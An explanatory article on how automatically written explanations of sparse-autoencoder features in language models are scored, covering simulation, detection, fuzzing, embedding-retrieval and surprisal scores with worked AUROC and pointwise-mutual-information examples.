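# Embedding-retrieval and surprisal scores for explanations of language-model features

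## What is a feature explanation, and how is it usually checked?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what happens inside another. These descriptions, called explanations, are of features, which are internal quantities that are zero on most text and positive on a particular kind of text, such as pronouns that refer to a woman. Each explanation is a guess based on a limited number of examples. A single model can have millions of features, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers usually give the explanation to another language model and test whether it can identify where the feature is active. Two other scores don't require a model to do this. One compares the embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) of the explanation and of a set of texts. The other measures how much the explanation helps a language model predict those texts.

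### From activations to an explanation

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents every token by a long vector of numbers, the activations. The single entries of this vector, the neurons, are hard to describe, because most of them respond in contexts that have little to do with one another. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for such networks, give its basic form. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer vector h, and a decoder tries to recover x from h:

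h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second makes h sparse by pushing most of its entries to zero. Each entry of h is one feature (many papers say "latent"), and its value on a token is the feature's activation there. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9b. On an average token, only 30 to 66 of those features are active, depending on the layer.

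This training doesn't name the features, so researchers look for names by running the model over a large body of text and recording where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus, in batches of 256 tokens, and then cut out passages of 32 tokens. A passage is an activating context for a feature if the feature is active on at least one of its tokens, and a non-activating context otherwise. The size of the sample limits which features researchers can explain. In the 131,000-feature autoencoders, about 15% of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens, and about 30% were active no more than 200 times.

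A language model, the explainer, then reads a list of activating contexts and is prompted for a short description of what they have in common. Delimiters mark the active tokens, and numbers after each passage give the strength of activation. The descriptions can be quite specific. Paulo and colleagues looked up features that were active in a sentence beginning "I spoke with her, and she had". For one feature in layer 5, the explainer had written "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". It had described another feature in the same layer as marking a pronoun at the start of a quotation.

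The quality of an explanation depends heavily on which contexts the explainer reads. A feature may be strongly active in a few passages and weakly active in very many, so researchers order the activating contexts by strength and divide them into ten equal groups, called deciles. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest contexts led the explainer to write about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. Contexts from the whole range produced a wider explanation that also included cushions, "buff" and the television series about Buffy. A judging model sorted 93% of test passages correctly with the wider explanation, against 74% with the narrow one. For another feature, the strongest contexts worked better. They produced an explanation about food and leftovers, with which the judge scored 89%. The wider sample produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles,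 and the score fell to 54%, hardly more than guessing.

For the same reason, testing only on the strongest contexts would score narrow explanations too highly. In their comparisons, Paulo and colleagues therefore scored each explanation on 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 random non-activating contexts.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

An explanation is useful if a reader who knows nothing else about the feature can use it to predict where the feature will be active. The common checks replace that reader with a language model, called the judge, and produce judged scores.

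*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation, the oldest of these methods. The judge reads the explanation and a passage, then predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relation and 0 for no linear relation. The task is hard because the judge has to both find the right token and estimate the strength of the activation.

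Detection has neither requirement. The judge reads whole, unmarked passages, five at a time in Paulo and colleagues' version, and answers 1 for each passage if it expects the feature to be active anywhere in it and 0 if not. In their example, the explanation is about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The judge should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

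Fuzzing again tests whether an explanation identifies where a feature activates, but not how strongly. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In the football example, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches are incorrect. To create incorrect cases, Paulo and colleagues mark random inactive tokens in activating contexts, whereas the fuzzing score on Neuronpedia, a public feature browser, marks random tokens in non-activating contexts, according to the site's *eleuther_fuzz* page.

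Detection and fuzzing complement each other. In detection, a judge can correctly accept a passage because the passage as a whole fits the explanation, even though the active token does not. Only fuzzing would reveal this mismatch.

### The explanation as a classifier

Both tests treat an explanation as a rule for classifying text by whether it activates the feature. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) had already treated explanations of neurons this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and found that even the explanations GPT-4 had scored highest were far from faithful. Paulo and colleagues define a good explanation as one that works as such a classifier, and they justify this by sparsity. They argue that if a feature is nearly always zero, most of its variance lies in whether it is active at all, and that a crude predictor can capture that part by outputting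 zero when it expects the feature to be inactive and the feature's average positive value otherwise.

A short calculation makes the argument more exact. Let p be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, μ its mean activation on those tokens and σ the standard deviation there. The total variance is pσ² + p(1 − p)μ², and a perfect yes-or-no predictor captures the second term. Its share of the whole is

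(1 − p)μ² / (σ² + (1 − p)μ²).

If the standard deviation σ of a feature's active values is half their mean μ, the yes-or-no predictor captures 67% of the variance when the feature is active on half of all tokens, and 80% when it is active on one token in a thousand. Sparsity raises this share, but when σ equals μ the share cannot exceed one half, however rare the feature is. Treating an explanation as a classifier therefore suits features that are roughly on or off, and loses more when activation strength carries meaning. Sorting whole contexts also loses which token was active.

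A classifier can be too broad or too narrow. A July 2024 post by the open-source research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only the word "stop" covers every activating context, so its recall (the share of activating contexts that it picks out) is high. But it also covers many other contexts, so its precision (the share of what it picks out that is activating) is low. An explanation that mentions "stop" only after "don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "won't".

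Precision depends heavily on the mix of texts in the test. Suppose a feature is active in one context in a thousand, and an explanation fits all of those contexts and 1% of the rest. On a balanced test of 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, the explanation fits about 101 contexts, and 100 of them activate the feature, so precision is 99%. In 100,000 contexts of ordinary text, it fits 100 activating and 999 non-activating contexts, so precision falls to 9%.

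### Counting pairs

Many scoring methods give each context a number rather than a yes or no, with higher numbers for contexts that seem to fit the explanation better. Calculating precision or recall from these numbers requires a cut-off, but calculating the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen activating context has a higher number than a randomly chosen non-activating one.

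The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one activating and one non-activating context in which the activating context scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose three activating contexts score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.31, and three non-activating contexts score 0.40, 0.22 and 0.15. The first two activating contexts score higher than all three non-activating ones, and the third scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 is what guessing gives, and a value below 0.5 means that non-activating contexts tend to score higher.

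AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, not their scale, so it can be used with both embedding similarities and changes in log-probability. It also works for a judge that answers only yes or no. In that case, it equals the average of the share of activating contexts the judge accepts and the share of non-activating contexts it rejects. Neuronpedia's fuzzing score is this average, computed on marked passages.

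The AUROC does not depend on how many contexts of each kind are in the test. The explanation with 99% precision on one mix and 9% on the other has an AUROC of 0.995 on both. A high AUROC therefore means that activating contexts tend to rank above non-activating ones, but it does not show how many false alarms the explanation would raise in ordinary text.

The usual measure for comparing two scoring methods over many explanations is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each score with its rank. It is 1 when both methods put the explanations in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

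### Where the scores come from

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published the simulation method in May 2023, before sparse autoencoders were in wide use. They had GPT-4 write and score explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over a thousand neurons had explanations that scored 0.8 or more, and OpenAI listed heavy computation among the method's limitations. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI applied the work to sparse autoencoder features and introduced detection and fuzzing, simpler tasks that smaller judges could manage. EleutherAI mentioned embeddings in that post only as an idea for later work, where they might be used to find counterexamples to an explanation or sentences close in meaning to a given one.

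Three months later, in October 2024, Paulo and colleagues, from the same group, released a paper that added the embedding score and the surprisal score. The embedding score treats the explanation as a search query and the contexts as documents to retrieve. The surprisal score is based on how much better a language model predicts a context when given the explanation. Both are AUROCs over activating and non-activating contexts. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

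Judged scores have remained the norm since. Karvonen and colleagues use a form of detection as the interpretability measure in their benchmark. Delphi, the software package that EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability* page describes, scores explanations by detection in its example command. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, call it the current standard for labelling features. In July 2026, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, examined how far such scores shift with the choice of corpus, sample and explainer. Three of its four measures were simulation, detection and fuzzing.

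### Scoring without a written verdict

Other ways of scoring explanations are wanted because language models produce answers one token at a time, which Paulo and colleagues identify as the bottleneck in scoring. Detection eases this by keeping answers very short, but testing millions of explanations, each on a few hundred contexts from all ten deciles, still requires a great many answers.

The score also depends on the judge. EleutherAI found that judges of different sizes give the same explanations different detection and fuzzing scores, so a low score may reflect a weak judge as well as a poor explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the explanation and asked the judge to find the odd one out among example passages, but they still needed a powerful model to get meaningful scores. Neuronpedia's fuzzing scores can also vary by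 chance, because its judge runs at a temperature of 0.7, which allows the same prompt to produce different answers.

If an embedding model, or a language model that only assigns probabilities, scores the explanation, the score still depends on how that model measures similarity or assigns probabilities. But the model doesn't have to write an answer, so it can't make formatting errors. It also gives each context a graded score, whereas a plain yes or no would score all accepted contexts the same. If the embedding model is small, researchers can also test many more contexts per feature, including those with the weak activations that make up most of a feature's range.

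## How does embedding retrieval score an explanation?

Embedding retrieval uses an embedding model, the kind of network behind many search engines, to compare an explanation with a mixture of activating and non-activating contexts. The explanation scores high if the model ranks the activating contexts as better matches for it than the non-activating ones.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

A text embedding is a list of numbers that an embedding model computes from a text. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and different lists to unrelated texts. Each list can be treated as a vector in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where the vectors of related texts point in roughly the same direction.

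Paulo and colleagues use Stella, a 400-million-parameter model that is much smaller than the language models that act as judges. Its embeddings contain 1,024 numbers by default, according to NovaSearch's documentation page, *stella en 400M v5*. Stella computes a vector for every token in the text, averages these vectors, passes the average through a linear layer and scales the result to length one.

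Cosine similarity measures how far two embeddings point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Stella's embeddings have length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity.

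NovaSearch illustrates this with two questions and two passages, and retrieval finds the right passage for each question. "What are some ways to reduce stress?" has a similarity of 0.84 to a passage about meditation and exercise, and 0.30 to a passage about green tea. A question about the benefits of green tea has a similarity of 0.81 to the tea passage and 0.33 to the meditation and exercise passage.

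### The explanation as a query

For the embedding score, Paulo and colleagues use their usual 100 activating and 100 random non-activating contexts. Stella embeds each context as a document, with nothing added, and embeds the explanation as a query, preceded by the instruction "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the explanation". The embedding score is the AUROC of the cosine similarities between the query and the 200 documents.

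In the football example, the passage about Gronkowski only has to rank above the one about months. No model has to classify either passage as similar enough to the explanation. The documents are embedded without an instruction, so their embeddings don't depend on the explanation, and scoring a second explanation of the same feature requires only one new embedding.

The instruction is there because Stella was trained with instructions. NovaSearch recommends two of them for most purposes, one for answering web searches and one for finding text with a similar meaning, because these two account for the vast majority of the training data. Neither suits an explanation well, because an explanation describes a property of a passage. "Third-person singular feminine pronouns" isn't a question that a passage could answer, and a passage containing the word "she" doesn't mean the same thing as the explanation.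 Paulo and colleagues therefore wrote their own instruction, for a kind of search that was probably rare in Stella's training data.

In their example of embedding scoring, the passages are plain text, without delimiters around the active tokens, so the embedding score, like the detection score, does not depend on which token was active. Adding delimiters would create another problem, because a random non-activating context has no active tokens to mark. The delimiters alone would make the activating and non-activating passages look different, whatever the explanation.

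EleutherAI's Delphi package includes an embedding scorer. It loads a small embedding model through Sentence Transformers, an open-source library, and runs the model without the text-generation software that Delphi's explainers and judges can use. The documentation doesn't specify whether the scorer marks active tokens before it embeds a passage. Anyone comparing new scores with those of Paulo and colleagues should check the code for this, and for which embedding model and instruction it uses.

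The choice of non-activating contexts matters just as much. EleutherAI's Delphi lets users replace the random ones with hard negatives, which are non-activating contexts close in meaning to activating ones. It finds them by embedding both kinds of context and searching for near neighbours. The documentation's example uses a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Hard negatives make any test stricter, but they probably disadvantage the embedding score especially, because the search selects contexts that an embedding model has trouble telling apart from activating ones. An embedding score on hard negatives is therefore not comparable with one on random contexts.

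### Ranking within one feature

Suppose a feature's three activating contexts have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.31 to its explanation, and three non-activating contexts have similarities of 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18. Pairing each activating context with each non-activating one gives nine pairs. The activating context has the higher similarity in every pair except 0.31 and 0.40, so the embedding score is 8/9, or about 0.89.

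A second feature might have activating contexts with similarities of 0.35, 0.28 and 0.21, and non-activating contexts with similarities of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08. The activating context has the higher similarity in all nine pairs, so the score is 1. This is higher than the first feature's score, even though every similarity is lower. The second feature's highest similarity, 0.35, is below the 0.40 of the first feature's misplaced non-activating context.

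Similarities depend on more than the quality of the explanation, such as its length, its wording and how technical its subject is, so a fixed cut-off would mix these up with quality. With a cut-off of 0.30 for both features, the first explanation would pick out four contexts, one of them wrongly, and the second only one. The AUROC avoids this problem because it compares contexts only with other contexts of the same feature, under the same explanation. A vague explanation that is about equally similar to all text will score close to 0.5, however high those similarities are.

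Ranking also discards the size of the difference between similarities. A pair counts as correct whether the similarities are 0.62 and 0.18 or 0.41 and 0.40, so two explanations that both score 1 may separate the contexts by very different margins.

The full test pairs each of 100 activating contexts with each of 100 non-activating contexts, giving 10,000 pairs. Each decile supplies ten of the activating contexts, so the embedding score is the simple average of ten AUROCs, one for each decile against all the non-activating contexts. Explanations that perform differently across the deciles can therefore get the same score. One that ranks the three strongest deciles perfectly and does no better than guessing on the other seven scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, but so can one that does moderately well on every decile. The ten separate values would distinguish these cases without extra computation.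 In a variant of the method that uses an example text in place of the explanation, Paulo and Belrose found the strongest decile easier to separate from non-activating text, so the values are likely to differ in practice.

### What is a typical score?

Paulo and colleagues report a median embedding score of 0.51 for random explanations, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the scores) of 0.44 to 0.57. The explanations their pipeline wrote for the features have a median of about 0.68 and an interquartile range of 0.57 to 0.80. At that median, almost a third of the pairs are in the wrong order.

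The two ranges meet at 0.57. A quarter of the random explanations score at least that much, and a quarter of the pipeline's own explanations score no more. Part of this overlap must come from poor explanations and from features that have no simple explanation. But the random explanations also vary more than one would expect. If an explanation had no relation at all to either group of contexts, the standard deviation of an AUROC with m activating and n non-activating contexts would be

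√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)),

which is 0.041 for 100 of each. The middle half of the scores would then lie between about 0.47 and 0.53. The actual range is more than twice as wide. A likely reason is that a feature's activating contexts resemble one another. A random explanation that happens to be near one of them is near many of them, and its score rises well above 0.5, while an explanation that is far from their shared subject falls well below. Drawing more contexts for the same feature would not remove this variation.

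With fewer contexts, the score depends more on which ones happen to be drawn. The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.092 for 20 contexts of each kind, so a score of 0.6 would not be unusual for an explanation unrelated to the feature.

Paulo and colleagues also varied how the explanations came about, on a set of more than 500 features. Most of their embedding scores lie close together:

| Condition | Median embedding score | Interquartile range |
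|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.44–0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8b as explainer | 0.64 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70b as explainer | 0.67 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as explainer | 0.70 | 0.58–0.81 |
| People as explainers (100 features) | 0.71 | 0.62–0.81 |
| Explainer reads 10 examples | 0.64 | 0.54–0.74 |
| Explainer reads 40 examples | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Examples of 16 tokens | 0.70 | 0.59–0.81 |
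| Examples of 64 tokens | 0.65 | 0.54–0.78 |
| Examples from the whole range of activation | 0.68 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Strongest examples only | 0.70 | 0.58–0.80 |

Given this spread between features, the standard error of the median is roughly 0.01 for 500 features and roughly 0.02 for 100. The gap between people and Claude is therefore too small to distinguish from sampling noise. The gaps between the smaller and larger Llama models and between 10 and 40 examples are more substantial. The stronger explainer and the additional examples both lead to higher scores, as they should if the score measures quality.

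The last two rows are more puzzling. When the explainer read only the strongest examples, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 and the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.72, but the median embedding score rose from 0.68 to 0.70. When the explainer reasoned step by step, the fuzzing median stayed at 0.76 and the embedding median fell from 0.68 to 0.65. Both changes in the embedding score are small, and the rise is hardly larger than chance could produce. They would make sense if the embedding score depended on an explanation's wording as well as its accuracy. Paulo and colleagues observe that the strongest examples often lead to more concise and specific explanations, and a short phrase with specific nouns probably gives an embedding model more to match than a long, abstract sentence.

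Paulo and colleagues also scored explanations of a randomly initialised, untrained autoencoder, and found medians of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. They give no embedding score for this control, so it is unknown how much of the gap between 0.51 and 0.68 an untrained autoencoder would cover.

### An earlier use in vision

Comparing embeddings to find out what a unit responds to predates sparse autoencoders for language models. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) used this approach to label neurons in image classifiers. It relies on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. The method can therefore compare a picture directly with a word.

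The method starts with a set of images and a list of candidate labels, by default the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP embeds all of them, and the dot product of every image with every word fills a large table:

P_ij = I_i · T_j

where I_i is the embedding of image i and T_j is the embedding of word j. The network under study then processes the same images, and its average activation on each image gives a second list of numbers for every neuron. The neuron's label is the word whose column in the table best matches that list. If a neuron is strongly active on the images that CLIP places near "nursery", and weakly active on the rest, its label is "nursery".

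How to measure the match turned out to be important. Plain cosine similarity between the two lists performed poorly, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it gives too much weight to the many images on which the neuron is hardly active. They had more success with a measure based on mutual information,

log p(t | B) − λ log p(t),

where t is a word, B is the set of images that activate the neuron most and λ is a constant. The first term rewards a word for fitting those images. The second lowers the score of words that would fit almost any image. In the version that worked best, an image belongs to B with some probability instead of being simply in or out.

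Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class, so its correct label is known. The method chose the exact class name for 58% of 267 such neurons in a network trained to recognise places. Network Dissection, an older method that needs images with hand-made labels for each pixel, did so for 44%. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, but in a check of 500 random neurons, the chosen words were a good match for 65.5% on average. Labelling all neurons in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, took four minutes.

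Oikarinen and Weng search 20,000 labels for the best one, whereas the embedding score rates a single existing explanation. That explanation can be a whole sentence, which no list of common words would contain. In terms of their table, the embedding score measures how well one column separates two groups of rows. It also avoids the problem they had with plain cosine similarity. The test has as many activating as non-activating contexts, so the inactive majority can't dominate the result, and explanations that fit everything get no credit. However, the AUROC ignores how strongly the feature is active, which their measure takes into account at least in part.

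### Would a better embedding model help?

Oikarinen and Weng expected their method to improve as better models of the same kind became available to replace CLIP. The same should hold for the embedding score, but when Paulo and colleagues tried a model with 7 billion parameters, more than 17 times as large as Stella, the scores were similar. They kept Stella, but considered the approach under-investigated.

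Their comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they don't name the larger model and embedding models differ in more than size. Both models may also have had the same difficulty with explanations as queries. *e5 mistral 7b instruct*, a well-known embedding model of the larger size, uses the same format as Stella, with a one-sentence instruction before the query and none before the documents. Its standard example is also a web search. If such models learn mostly from web searches and similar sentences, a larger one could be much better at search but hardly better at matching "a pronoun that signals the start of a quotation" with an instance of such a pronoun.

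Instructions are worth testing separately. Sentence Transformers' *Training with Prompts* describes an experiment in which a model trained with short prompts before its texts did better than the same model without them at every evaluation except the first. Another version, which left the prompt's tokens out of the average that forms the embedding, did worse than both. So the words before a query are part of what the embedding represents, and a model works best with the kind of prompt it was trained on. Training an embedding model on pairs of descriptions and matching passages would follow the same logic, and might help more than adding parameters.

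Qwen3 Embedding 4B, the model behind the service in UC San Diego's *Embeddings*, has ten times as many parameters as Stella. It also lets users choose the length of the vector, but that makes little difference here. Stella already offers lengths from 512 to 8,192 numbers, and NovaSearch reports that going from 1,024 to 8,192 raises Stella's score on a standard benchmark by only 0.001.

Multi-vector encoders, which Sentence Transformers now supports, are a larger departure. They keep a separate vector for every token instead of averaging them into one. To compare a query with a document, such a model finds the best match in the document for each token of the query, and then averages over the query's tokens:

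s(q, d) = (1/n) Σ_i max_j (q_i · d_j)

Here q_i is the vector of the i-th of the query's n tokens, and d_j is the vector of the j-th token in the document. Using separate token vectors could be an advantage for features, because many of them are active on a single token in a context of 32, and averaging over the whole context gives that token's vector a weight of only about 3%. With separate vectors, one matching token can raise the similarity noticeably. However, the score includes a match for every token of the explanation, even those in stock phrases such as "words related to", and each context needs 32 vectors instead of one.

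*DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation fails, scores explanations of features from Neuronpedia by detection and by embedding, among other measures. Its embedding score still uses the simpler design, which is the AUROC of cosine similarities between one sentence embedding for the explanation and one for each example, with random non-activating examples for contrast. A newer embedding model could replace Stella without any other change to the calculation. The better test of an improvement is whether the newer model widens the gap in score between a feature's own explanation and a random one on the same contexts. A higher average score would not be enough, since the model might also raise the scores of poor explanations.

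## How does surprisal scoring measure what an explanation tells a model?

Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict text. Adding an accurate explanation to the model's prompt should improve its predictions of the feature's activating contexts, but help little on other text. For example, a description of positions in American football should make a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski more probable, while the description "Sentences about dogs" should not.

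### Surprisal and cross-entropy loss

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of the token that actually comes next is the negative logarithm of its probability:

s = −log p

The term "surprisal" comes from information theory, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out that it doesn't imply that a model feels anything. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, and less probable tokens have higher surprisals. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, while one with probability 1/100 has 4.61 nats. Base-2 logarithms give bits instead, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

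The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The surprisal of the passage is therefore a sum:

−log p(x) = −Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy loss, which is this surprisal on real text, usually averaged over tokens. If a context of 32 tokens has a total loss of 96 nats, the average is 3 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% per token.

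### The information value of an explanation

Paulo and colleagues compare the probability of a context under two descriptions. They define the information value of an explanation z for a context x as

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃),

where z̃ is a fixed description, "Various unrelated sentences", that is the same for every feature. Since log-probability is the negative of the total loss, the information value is the number of nats by which the loss falls when the explanation takes the place of the fixed description. It is negative if the explanation makes the context harder to predict.

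The surprisal score is the AUROC of the information values, so it is high when these values tend to be higher for activating contexts than for non-activating ones.

The information value of a passage is the sum of the gains on its tokens, which can vary widely. In the football passage, the explanation probably makes "Patriots" and "tight end" much more likely. It can add little to the probability of "Gronkowski", because "Patriots tight end Rob" already makes that name likely under any description. An explanation therefore tends to help most near the start of a passage, before the subject is clear. The sum also includes tokens on which the feature is inactive, so the surprisal score, like the detection and embedding scores, doesn't show whether an explanation identifies the right token.

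### One prompt, two descriptions

Paulo and colleagues use the base version of Llama 3.1 70b as the scorer. A base model has been trained only to predict text, not to act as a chat assistant, so their prompt is a document for it to continue. The first line introduces a description of some feature of text and a list of examples that contain it. Several descriptions follow, each with a few matching fragments of text. One covers the Antichrist, the Apocalypse and related conspiracy theories, and others cover four-digit years, banking, and the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

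The explanation under test then serves as the next description, with the context as a sentence that supposedly fits it. The scorer computes the loss on the context's tokens, then repeats the calculation with "Various unrelated sentences" as the description, which gives two losses per context.

The solved examples probably matter for two reasons. They make the layout predictable, so the loss reflects a passage's content more than its format. They also show that the sentences match their descriptions, which makes the model more likely to use the description in its predictions. The year and "The" examples cover patterns of form, which many features follow, as well as topics.

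A chat model would suit this task less well. Its further training shifts its probabilities towards the answers an assistant should give, and its usual input format adds markers for the user and assistant turns. *Perplexity*, a documentation page from the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends sending raw text for loss calculations because such markers would distort the result. Paulo and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70b for simulation, detection and fuzzing, which require the model to follow instructions.

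The method also requires the log-probability of each token in the prompt, because the scorer evaluates an existing passage. A service that returns only the text a model writes therefore can't be used. In the institute's evaluation software, only two of the supported model providers, vLLM and SageMaker, supply these log-probabilities. EleutherAI's Delphi package gets them by loading a base model directly through a Hugging Face library, which in practice requires a model whose weights are available.

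Anyone implementing the score also has to choose between total and average loss. The definition uses the total log-probability of a context, but many software libraries return the average loss per token. Both give the same ranking if every context has the same number of tokens. In the experiments of Paulo and colleagues, each context is 32 tokens long under Gemma's tokenizer, but Llama's tokenizer divides the text differently. The contexts can therefore differ slightly in length for Llama, and total and average loss may then rank some of them differently.

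### A worked example

Suppose a feature has three activating contexts, A to C, and three non-activating ones, D to F, with these total losses in nats:

| Context | Loss with fixed description | Loss with explanation | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (activating) | 96 | 90 | 6 |
| B (activating) | 110 | 107 | 3 |
| C (activating) | 80 | 79.5 | 0.5 |
| D (non-activating) | 100 | 101 | −1 |
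| E (non-activating) | 88 | 88.5 | −0.5 |
| F (non-activating) | 120 | 116 | 4 |

A has a higher information value than all three non-activating contexts. B and C have higher values than D and E, but lower values than F. Seven of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the surprisal score is 7/9, or about 0.78.

A gain of a few nats is a large change in probability. The explanation makes context A about 400 times as probable, since e⁶ is about 403, and context C about 1.6 times as probable. The AUROC does not measure the size of these gains.

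Contexts like F lower the score of a reasonable explanation. If the explanation is about football positions, F could be a passage about building a stadium. The feature is inactive there, but a prompt about football still makes some of the passage's words easier to predict.

### Why compare twice?

Some text is hard to predict under any description, such as a list of unusual names, and some is easy, such as a standard copyright notice. Subtracting one loss from the other keeps these differences from affecting the ranking. Ranking the six contexts only by their loss with the explanation, lowest first, puts six of the nine pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.67. Ranking them by their loss with the fixed description also puts six pairs in the right order. The explanation contributes nothing to the 0.67, which is above 0.5 because C happens to be easy text and F happens to be hard.

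Comparing activating contexts with non-activating ones removes any gain that all texts share. An explanation might lower every loss because its wording fits the prompt better than "Various unrelated sentences" does. If it lowered all six losses by another 2 nats, the average gain on activating contexts would rise from 3.2 to 5.2 nats, and a score based on that average would also rise. The surprisal score would stay at 0.78, because adding the same amount to all the information values doesn't change their order.

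Gains can still differ between texts for reasons unrelated to the feature. A passage with a high loss has more room for improvement, so a description that is only roughly right about subject or style may help most on difficult text. If a feature's activating contexts are harder to predict than random text, a poor explanation could then score above 0.5. The losses with the fixed description can help detect this problem. If they alone separate the activating from the non-activating contexts, the two groups differ in difficulty, and the surprisal score needs more cautious interpretation.

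### Pointwise mutual information

The information value is close to a standard quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much one particular item reveals about another. For a context x and an explanation z,

PMI(x, z) = log [p(x | z) / p(x)] = log [p(z | x) / p(z)].

Pointwise mutual information is positive if the explanation makes the context more probable, zero if the two are independent, and negative if the explanation makes the context less probable. It is symmetric, so the explanation gives as much information about the context as the context gives about the explanation. Mutual information is the average of this quantity over all pairs of explanations and contexts.

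The unconditional probability p(x) doesn't appear in the surprisal score. The probability under the fixed description takes its place. Adding and subtracting log p(x) shows what this substitution does:

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃) = PMI(x, z) − PMI(x, z̃)

The information value therefore equals the explanation's PMI with the context only if the fixed description carries no information about the context, meaning their PMI is zero. All these probabilities also depend on the solved examples in the prompt.

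*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains why a substitute can work better than the unconditional probability. The paper studies multiple-choice questions, where the obvious method is to pick the option the model gives the highest probability. One question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "Whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over all possible answers, including "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then get a lower probability than a worse option, such as "Puddle", merely because its wording is rare.

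PMI corrects for rare wording by dividing by the answer's unconditional probability. But Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of this probability "vary wildly", because the models they used, GPT-2 and GPT-3, had not learned to assign probabilities to isolated fragments of documents. They therefore measured the answer's probability after a short, neutral piece of the prompt instead. To choose between "it was crowded" and "it was 3am" as the end of "The bar closed because", they divided each ending's probability after the whole phrase by its probability after "because" alone. Like "Various unrelated sentences" in the surprisal score, "because" sets up the same kind of text without the information under test.

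The correction often made a large difference. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, from 33.2% with raw probability to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging the log-probability over tokens gave 77.2%. So subtracting a baseline does not always improve the ranking, and the evidence from short answers may not fully apply to passages of 32 tokens.

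Holtzman and colleagues also ranked answers by the baseline alone, ignoring the question, to check whether the question helped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a smaller GPT-3 model scored 62.2% this way and 53.5% with the PMI correction. The same check for surprisal scoring is to rank contexts by their loss with the fixed description.

PMI can also be estimated from a model's written answers. *PromptNCE* (2026) develops five ways to do this by prompting, the most direct of which is to ask a model for the value. Scoring explanations this way would rely on a written verdict, which surprisal scoring avoids.

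### What would a different fixed description change?

Replacing one fixed description with another, z̃₁ with z̃₂, changes the information value of a context by

log p(x | z̃₁) − log p(x | z̃₂).

This quantity doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is the same for every context, it shifts all the information values equally and the score stays the same. If it differs between contexts, it can change the order of the values. In the worked example, suppose another fixed description gave context C a loss of 84.5 nats instead of 80 and left the other contexts unchanged. The information value of C would rise to 5, above that of F, and the score would rise from 0.78 to 0.89 even though the explanation was the same.

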